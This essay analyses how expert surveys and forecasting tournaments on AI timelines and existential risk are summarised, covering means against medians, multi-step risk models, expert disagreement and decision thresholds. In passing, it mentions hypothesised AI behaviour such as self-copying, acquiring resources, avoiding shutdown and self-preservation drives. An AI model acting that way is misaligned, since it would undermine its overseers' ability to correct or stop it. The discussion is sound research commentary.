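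Averaging years works badly because a few very late dates dominate the mean. In an early poll, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups for dates and let them choose any year from 2012 to 5000. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040 and the mean was 2081. ESPAI, which set no upper limit, asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. The median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

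The median avoids this problem, and it gives the same curve in both directions. If most experts put at least a 50% chance on arrival by 2047, then most experts' curves reach 50% in 2047 or earlier, since these are two descriptions of the same people. (With an even number of experts there can be a small gap, because the median falls between two answers.)

ESPAI's published curves use the arithmetic mean of the probabilities for each year, and the headline date of 2047 is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. Sarma and colleagues call this date a "median estimate", which suggests that half of the researchers gave an earlier date and half a later one. There is no such date in the raw answers. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, or 2043. Among those who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median was 30% for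 20 years ahead and reached 50% only at 40 years, or 2063.

### Which choices moved the survey's dates

Adamczewski changed several parts of the analysis at once. He used flexible curves, took the median instead of the mean, and merged the answers about tasks with the answers about occupations, which gave much later dates, weighting the two questions equally.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
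|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, arithmetic mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, gamma curves, arithmetic mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculation for occupations gives 2110 and the survey's own paper gives 2116, a small difference that suggests the details of curve fitting matter little. All of these dates are much later than some specialists now forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI systems that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

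The choice of question matters most at the far end of the curve, where switching from tasks to occupations moves the 80% date by more than seven centuries. Adamczewski merged the two because he expects a single headline figure to spread regardless of what analysts do, and he would rather it drew on all the answers. Of the 20 articles he checked that cite the survey, seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and the other gave both.

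The pooling rule also matters a great deal. In every case he plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. For example, if three experts put the chance of arrival by some early year at 1%, 2% and 90%, the mean is 31% and the median is 2%. If their answers for a much later year are 10%, 98% and 99%, the mean is 69% and the median is 98%. The minority answer pulls the mean toward the middle in both years, which makes the mean curve flatter and the future look more uncertain.

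This also explains the strange date of 2843. If a quarter of respondents give almost no chance of full automation by a certain year, the mean for that year can't go much above 75%, even if everyone else is certain. The mean can reach 80% only for a later year, by which these respondents consider automation more likely. The median reaches 80% much sooner, because only half of the respondents need to give a probability that high.

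Adamczewski judges that switching from mean to median has a high impact on the numbers, but his confidence that it is an improvement is "very low". He is highly confident that the flexible curves are an improvement, but rates their impact as minimal. He chose the median mainly because it doesn't depend on the direction of pooling, which is convenient but doesn't make it more accurate. So the analyst who has looked at these data most closely can't say whether the more dispersed or the more concentrated curve better summarizes what researchers believe.

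### Multiplying uncertain steps

Some estimates of p(doom) come from breaking a catastrophe into stages. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six conditions that would all have to hold and gave each a probability that assumed the earlier ones held. Multiplying the six probabilities gave about 5%. Alex Bates adapted the model in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 entry in a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, offered prizes for changing its views about AI.

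Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates asked respondents to assume that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones hold | Pooled answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
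| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately sets AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets into situations where it could do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six | 18.7% |

When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the pooled answer was 23.2%, reasonably close to the 18.7% obtained by multiplying the pooled figures for the six steps. But that multiplication leaves out the uncertainty in each figure. To include it, Bates picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why we see no signs of alien civilisations.

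The results were heavily skewed towards low risk, because one low answer can lower a product more than any high answer can raise it. For example, six steps of 60% each multiply to 4.7%. If one step drops to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, but if one rises to 100%, the product reaches only 7.8%. About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, while around one in 20 were 50% or more. Bates summarised them with the geometric mean of odds, which came to 1.6%, and concluded that "means are misleading" when people are this uncertain about each step.

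Most of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the pooling rules rather than from accounting for uncertainty. The 18.7% comes from pooling the answers to each step by the geometric mean of odds. Using the arithmetic mean for each step instead gives a product of about 9.7%. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 simulated products is also about 9.7%, because the average product of independent random draws equals the product of their averages. So the random drawing spread the results out without lowering their mean. The figure falls to 1.6% only when the simulated products, most of which are close to zero, are themselves pooled by the geometric mean of odds. That rule gives more weight to extreme answers, which raised the estimates for the individual steps but lowered the final figure.

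The random drawing causes a different problem by mixing answers from different people. If one expert gives 10% for each of the six steps and another gives 99%, their own totals are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Mixing their answers at random creates 64 possible combinations, 62 of which neither expert believes, and the mean falls to 2.6%. Real respondents are less consistently optimistic or pessimistic. Still, when Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, the arithmetic mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates accepted that this mixing was the method's most serious weakness.

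### Betting odds and the shape of the distribution

Critics also objected that no one should bet using 1.6% as the probability. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two urns you draw from. One has 1 red ball in 100 and the other has 49 in 100. The chance of drawing red is 25%, the arithmetic mean of 1% and 49%, so a bet that wins $80 on red and loses $20 otherwise earns $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 9%. Anyone who relied on that figure would expect to lose $11 on average, and so would turn down a good bet.

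Bates's own results show the same problem. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is 50% or more, those cases alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6%.

Bates was not much attached to the 1.6%, and had written that the point was to get people to look past summary statistics to the distribution. Bates later compared the situation to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. If one electrician's houses have a 50% risk and everyone else's have 1%, no house actually has a 10% risk. It is sensible to find out who did the wiring, then sell the house if it was that electrician and stop worrying if it wasn't.

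This is a good reason to want the distribution, but it doesn't justify the headline number, and it applies only if there is something like the electrician to find out about. A fair coin's 50% chance of heads could also be described as a 100% chance in half of all possible worlds and a 0% chance in the other half, but that wouldn't help anyone decide how to bet. Bates's distribution, which comes from recombining the opinions of 42 people, shows that most combinations of their answers give a low risk. That is weaker than Bates's claim that we probably live in a low-risk world.

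The skew also depends on the structure of the model. When six steps must all happen, one low answer makes the total small. If AI could instead cause a catastrophe by any of several separate routes, a single high answer would make the total large, so the same method would tend to produce alarming results. Bates acknowledged that the essay tested only one kind of model.

The self-described experts gave a higher overall risk than the full group, 29.6% against 18.7%. The totals don't show that more than half of this difference comes from one step, the chance that a misbehaving AGI would go on to disempower humanity. The experts put that chance at 75.9%, compared with 57.0% for all respondents. On most of the other steps, the two groups were only a few percentage points apart.

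## What the spread of expert beliefs looks like

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gives the most detailed picture of how much informed people's estimates differ. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

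Participants spent four months answering dozens of questions, writing their reasons and arguing in teams that mixed the two groups. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the institute also experimented with bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

In a forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

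| AI causes human extinction by | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |

The two groups disagree most about 2030 when measured by the ratio between their estimates, but most about 2100 when measured by the absolute gap. Both measures are valid, so saying that experts "disagree more" about one date than another means little without specifying which measure is used.

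### Eleven orders of magnitude

Most of the superforecasters' answers for 2100 cluster near zero on an ordinary chart, but a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, shows very large differences among them. The highest of the 88 answers is about 100 billion times the lowest answer above zero, and some people answered exactly 0%.

The 29 AI experts' answers were closer together. Two were far below the rest, and the others were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Their answers for 2030 were much more scattered, ranging from one in 100 billion to one in ten, according to the pseudonymous blogger titotal in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The 15 generalists in existential risk agreed most, with answers for 2100 that differed by a factor of roughly ten to a hundred.

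A range depends only on its highest and lowest values, so a single odd answer can widen it by several orders of magnitude. But even without the two outliers, the AI experts' answers for 2100 differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, so 3% is a poor guide to what any one of them thinks.

The tournament's published confidence intervals can make expert beliefs look less spread out than they are. One reader commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the intervals for total extinction risk looked narrow, with upper bounds only two to five times the lower bounds. Another reader pointed out that the intervals, like a survey's margin of error, apply only to each group's median.

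### Four months of argument

The debate hardly narrowed these differences. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They point out that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, because people who pool what they know should usually move closer together. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody can check the forecast for decades.

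Two findings fit that explanation. The strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The institute also found that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every risk.

The second result is weaker evidence against high estimates than it may seem. People tend to assume that others think as they do. In a group where most estimates are low, someone with a very high estimate will therefore tend to predict the others' estimates badly, whether or not the high estimate is right.

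In comments on the announcement, former participants gave more mundane reasons for the stalemate. One said that their team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that feedback often took so long (more than a week) that they had forgotten their original reasoning by then. Another doubted that people could work through such a complicated subject in comment threads. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

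### Sceptics and worriers work together

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to find out what divided them and what evidence would change their minds. The team recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved them.

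The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants debated online and in paired video calls, where each had to summarize the other's views.

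| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so a journalist could report that they had become either more worried or less worried, depending on the statistic used. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of those six attributed their change to how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI since the release of GPT-4, not to anything a sceptic had told them.

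The two sides understood each other's arguments. In a survey at the end, each side listed its opponents' best arguments, and the list closely matched the one its opponents gave. The sceptics had also questioned AI risk specialists directly and read material that the concerned side's allies recommended. People can summarize an argument without appreciating its strength, but the gap remained after all this, so ignorance of the other side's case can't explain much of it.

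The team then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would move people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

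That change is small partly because a person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%. Those cases alone would contribute 0.2 percentage points to the average, which is already more than 0.1%. Someone who is nearly certain can't consistently expect to change their mind much, so a sceptic's low estimate limits how much agreement can be expected in advance from resolving any crux. A surprise could still move a sceptic a long way.

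### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides were much closer on some other questions. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

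Much of the disagreement is about timing. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. A question with a deadline of 2100, which falls between those dates, makes a disagreement about timing look like one about whether AI is dangerous at all. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

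But timing and definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. When the team asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median estimate was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the sceptical group. So the two groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

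Some of these differences reflect general views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A p(doom) of 0.12% or 20% therefore partly reflects how much the person giving it trusts such arguments.

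### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for similar patterns among a wider group. In the survey, 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning, most of them academics, rated how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously.

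Many people don't fit neatly into either cluster. Field's diagram links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. In the full sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that its loudest advocates exaggerate it.

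Field also asked about ideas from AI safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the theory that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Another idea, "scalable oversight", refers to ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

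Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but it is at least as plausible that people read more about AI risk because they already worry about it. The two explanations are harder to separate because the survey had a response rate of about 10%, and most of its few safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. Field also gave respondents a short reading, usually a warning about technology, which had no clear effect on their views. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent far longer with the arguments and barely changed their views either. Teaching researchers the vocabulary may improve the debate, but there is little sign that it would bring their estimates closer together.

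### Where arguments part

Another way to find the source of a disagreement is to break each argument into its premises. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to do this for what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and identified the points on which the two speakers couldn't both be right. The paper calls a disagreement a "root" disagreement if it would remain after the two speakers settled all the others.

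| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the remainder. Speakers mention current facts most often but disagree about them much less often than that would suggest. About two thirds of the root disagreements are about how things work or what will happen.

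Field cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose p(doom) is near zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) is 99%, as the two extremes. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, which would give people time to develop countermeasures, as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine and argues that people would get no second attempt after a failure.

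The models had to infer many unstated premises, including 42.5% of those about values, and may have missed values that speakers took for granted. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and most of the people compared never debated each other. Still, Koçak and colleagues used a different method from the adversarial collaboration and reached much the same conclusion about existential risk. Evidence could in principle settle disagreements about causes and forecasts, but because the cruxes were weak, little of it seems likely to arrive before 2030.

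### Other fears about AI

These studies mostly concern one type of disaster, but many people who worry about AI are thinking of something else. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found this in a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 types of risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended.

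When experts each chose the three risks that worried them most over the next five years, no risk was chosen by anything close to a majority of them.

| Risk | Share of experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems themselves | 21.6% |

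If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5% of the lists. The most common choice appeared on just over a quarter of them, only about twice that rate. Two experts could both say they were "very worried about AI" and have no risk in common. One might fear that hackers will use AI to attack power grids, and the other that a few companies will become too powerful. A government that protected power grids from these attacks would reassure only the first expert.

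Assuming that governments and companies take no extra measures, the study's experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. The study set a much lower bar for catastrophe than the tournament did, so these numbers don't necessarily conflict with the tournament's. In the study, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (a threshold Hurricane Katrina passed), or damage to society on a comparable scale. The tournament counted only events that killed more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people.

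Adding up the 24 estimates would not give an overall risk either. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If they all tended to happen together, the chance could be only slightly higher than that of the most likely one, about 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated. They did not ask for the combined probability, so even a careful study of AI risk may not give a single figure for it.

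### How unsure one forecaster can be

Individual forecasters are often far less certain than their headline dates suggest. In January 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project published forecasts for the arrival of superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at all cognitive tasks). The 10th and 90th percentiles were more than a century apart.

Few readers would guess this from the title *AI 2027*. When the group published the scenario in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. The newspapers that compared 2027 with medians the group published afterwards could easily have overstated the revision. Suppose a forecaster's most likely year is 2027 and their median moves from 2029 to 2030. The forecast has moved by one year, but comparing 2027 with 2030 makes it look like three. Either change is small next to a range of more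 than a century.

A median can also hide an unusually shaped distribution. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes better than any human expert, would happen before 2029.

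Erdil's early probability is surprisingly high for someone with a median 14 years away, even though an explosion and full automation are not the same event. If full automation had the same chance of arriving each year until it happened, a median of 2040 would imply only about a 10% chance before 2029. Erdil's chance of an explosion alone is twice that. Erdil seems to be weighing two different futures, one in which AI research starts accelerating itself very soon and one in which progress takes decades. A reader who hears only "2040" will probably imagine the second and assume there is plenty of time.

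### Disagreement and noise

Some of the spread in p(doom) probably has little to do with AI. titotal compares estimating the chance of extinction with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who knows almost nothing about Tanzania still knows that it has fewer people than the largest countries and more than a microstate, which limits how wrong a guess can be. Small probabilities have no similar lower limit. One in a million and one in a trillion both feel "very unlikely", although they differ by a factor of a million.

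Modesty can cause large errors in the other direction. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because a lower figure would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high.

Estimates like Carlsmith's, which multiply the probabilities of several steps, vary even more. If one person's probability is three times another's on each of six steps, their final estimates differ by a factor of 729.

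Switching from percentages to odds sharply lowered the public's estimates and might also affect experts' estimates. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that even a much weaker effect could shift their answers by a factor of a thousand.

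The adversarial collaboration suggests that the smallest estimates are the least stable. The lowest estimate among the sceptics rose a thousandfold during the project, from one in a billion to one in a million, while the group's median barely changed. One sceptic's estimate rose only because the first answer contained a typing error. A misplaced zero in an estimate this small can add an order of magnitude to a chart of the spread without visibly changing the mean.

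Which side looks more divided depends on whether estimates are compared as ratios or in percentage points. At the start, the sceptics' highest estimate was 30 million times their lowest, compared with 16 times among the concerned. In percentage points, the sceptics were at most 3 apart and the concerned were up to 61 apart. The sceptics mostly differed over how close to zero the probability was, which may not reflect any difference in what they expect to happen, whereas a concerned participant at 4% and another at 65% expect quite different futures.

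Close agreement among experts can also mislead. titotal describes how a well-known thinker's rough guess of 5% might become the respectable answer in a small community as others adopt it or adjust it slightly. The tournament's 15 generalists in existential risk may have agreed because they knew the subject best, or because they had read the same books and talked to the same people. The effective altruism movement has long treated preventing extinction as a priority, and about 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

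The gap between roughly 0.1% and 20% is much harder to dismiss as noise. It lasted through eight weeks of scrutiny, and people on each side could explain it by their other beliefs. Not all of those beliefs are about AI. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Perhaps some people think civilisation is more fragile than others do, in which case a p(doom) combines a view about AI with a view about how well humanity copes with danger of any kind.

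We can't yet tell from forecasters' records which view is right, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk. Researchers could more easily measure the noise in forecasters' answers by asking the same people the same question twice, a few weeks apart, once as a percentage and once as odds. If a typical forecaster's two answers differed by a factor of a hundred, a hundredfold difference between two forecasters would be no evidence that they disagree.

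## When one number is enough for a decision

A single number is enough for some decisions, however widely experts disagree, provided it is the right number. Whether to fund an AI safety programme may be one of these decisions. Other decisions also depend on how much experts disagree, so two panels with the same average can justify different choices.

### The cost of an error

The best single estimate depends on how harmful different errors would be. Statisticians describe this with a loss function and choose the estimate with the lowest expected loss. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out which estimate suits which loss function. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the best estimate is the mean. If it grows in proportion to the error, the best estimate is the median. If errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, the best estimate is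 some other quantile, such as the 10th percentile, which has a tenth of the distribution below it.

Suppose a ministry wants emergency plans ready by the time AI matches top human experts, and each year of being late is nine times as bad as each year of being early. Moving the target one year earlier avoids nine units of loss if AI arrives before the target and adds one unit if it arrives after, so the best target is the year by which there is a one-in-ten chance that AI has arrived. On Daniel Kokotajlo's curve, that year is 2027. The same curve makes the best target 2030, the median, if both errors are equally bad, and some year after 2050 if being early is nine times as bad.

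People who ask for a "best guess" rarely say which kind they want, such as the mean or the median, and scoring the answers with the wrong loss function can reward bad forecasters. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. One knew how the price was generated and reported its true mean each day, one always said 5, and one always said 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest average squared error. But the one who always said 0.05 had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the price was usually well below its mean. An equally informed forecaster who reported the median, knowing that absolute error was the test, scored 0.86.

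The same choice arises with the ten-expert panel, whose answers have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.4%. Suppose one of the ten answers is correct, each is equally likely to be the correct one, and someone has to guess its value.

| Guess | Average absolute error (points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.6 | 657 |
| 16.4% | 18.2 | 528 |

The median is the better guess of an expert's estimate if we want to minimize the average absolute error, and the mean is better if we want to minimize the average squared error. Both measure how far the guess is from the expert's estimate, whereas a government's losses come from a catastrophe happening or from paying to prevent one that was never going to happen.

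A statistician can record a catastrophe as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The mean of that variable is the probability of catastrophe, as Gneiting notes. Its median is the more likely outcome, so anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 16.4% and wants to minimise absolute error should answer 0. Minimising absolute error can therefore justify 5% as a guess at what the right expert said, but not as the panel's probability of catastrophe.

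### Why the mean can be enough

Suppose a safety programme costs 10 units and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the programme is worth 0.1 × p × 1,000, or 100p units.

An official who uses the panel's median values the programme at 5 units and rejects it. An official who uses the mean values it at 16.4 units and accepts it. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the second official is correct, because the programme's expected value is

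(100p₁ + 100p₂ + … + 100p₁₀) ÷ 10 = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) ÷ 10.

The right-hand side is 100 times the mean. The individual answers affect the result only through their sum, so ten experts who all said 16.4% would justify the same decision.

The average of the experts' probabilities is enough for any one-off choice whose payoff depends only on whether the event happens. If the payoff is x when the event happens and y when it doesn't, the expected payoff is px + (1 − p)y, or y + p(x − y). This is a straight line in p, so averaging the expected payoffs across the experts' probabilities gives the same result as calculating the expected payoff at their average probability. Risk aversion doesn't change this. Someone who dreads large losses can count catastrophe as a loss of 5,000 instead of 1,000, and the expected payoff is still a straight line in p.

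The assumption that each expert is equally likely to be right is harder to defend. The US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP) noted in its 2009 guide to handling scientific uncertainty in decisions that choosing experts is nothing like drawing a random sample, since one outlier may be right and everyone else wrong. An official can trust some experts more than others and use a weighted mean. To reject the programme, the official would have to give the two experts with the highest estimates (50% and 70%) little more than a third of the weight of each of the others. That is a judgement about those two experts' credibility, and the official should make it openly. Using the median gives their figures almost no influence without any such judgement.

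### Thresholds

The programme is worth funding if p is above its cost divided by 100, which here is 10%. Choosing the median or the mean changes the decision only if the programme costs between 5 and 16.4 units. Officials using either average would fund it at 3 units and reject it at 30. Judging whether a probability is above or below a threshold is often easier than estimating it, and an official who works out the threshold first may find that every plausible figure lies on the same side.

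Some economists argue that one number is enough to make decisions about spending on AI safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified even without counting the benefits to future generations.

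By the same rough calculation, if spending 5% of GDP is reasonable for a 1% risk, spending 1% of GDP is reasonable for a 0.2% risk. AI researchers' average estimates, 5% and 16%, are both above that threshold, so it hardly matters which one is used. But this assumes the money would remove the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, the threshold would rise to 2%, which is still below both averages but above the 0.38% that the median superforecaster gave for extinction by 2100. So anyone relying on this argument needs evidence about how much the money would reduce the risk.

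A drastic measure requires a higher probability of catastrophe to justify it than a cheap one does. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety, and that in some cases people would be better off not developing transformative AI. An official could reasonably decide that an estimate is high enough to justify research but too low to justify a ban.

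Some comparisons don't depend on p. Suppose a rival programme removes a twentieth of the same risk for 4 units. It is worth 50p, or 12.5p per unit spent, while the original programme is worth 10p per unit. The rival is better value whether p is 1% or 50%. Kantor (2019), in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, makes this point about defences against terrorism, where experts' estimates can be inaccurate as long as all are inflated by the same factor. This shortcut fails when the alternatives address different risks, unless all the estimates use the same scale.

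### What it is worth to learn who is right

So far the official has had to decide immediately. If there is time to investigate first, the spread matters. This table shows what the 10-unit programme would gain or lose if each expert were right.

| Expert's p(doom) | Value of the programme | Gain after paying 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | −9.9 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | −9.5 |
| 1% | 1 | −9 |
| 2% | 2 | −8 |
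| 5% (two experts) | 5 | −5 |
| 10% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | +10 |
| 50% | 50 | +40 |
| 70% | 70 | +60 |

An official who funds the programme immediately gains 6.4 units on average. An official who could first learn which expert was right would fund it only if that expert was one of the top three, and would gain (10 + 40 + 60) ÷ 10, or 11 units, on average. The value of information is the difference, 4.6 units, all of which comes from not wasting money when one of the six lowest experts is right.

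If all ten experts said 16.4%, learning which of them was right would be worth nothing. The unanimous panel and the divided one justify the same immediate decision but very different research budgets. With either panel, a perfect prediction of whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 8.4 units. When the experts disagree, finding out which one is right captures some of that value.

Only information that might change the decision has any value. Here the official would gain nothing from learning whether the right figure is 50% or 70%, or whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million. The official needs to know only whether the right expert is one of the top three. A study that answered that question correctly 80% of the time would be worth 1.5 units, but one that was correct 70% of the time would be worth nothing, because even a reassuring result would leave the mean at 10.1%,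 just above the threshold. Even the best cruxes from the adversarial collaboration were weak, so learning the answer to one would rarely change a decision unless the official's estimate was already close to the threshold.

Waiting can also make the programme less effective. Suppose the official could learn exactly which experts were right, but only after a delay that halved the programme's effect. The average gain would then be 4 units, less than the 6.4 from funding the programme immediately. Disagreement among experts is therefore a reason to pay for research, but only sometimes a reason to postpone action.

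Some researchers ask experts how sure they are of their own probabilities. CCSP advises against this in most cases, on the grounds that a probability already expresses uncertainty and there is no "true" probability to be unsure about. It allows an exception for describing how new evidence might change an estimate. Suppose an expert and a novice both give an event a 30% chance. They should make the same bets today, but the novice should expect to change their estimate much more after reading the literature. That difference is useful to an official deciding whether to commission research.

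### Two panels with the same median date

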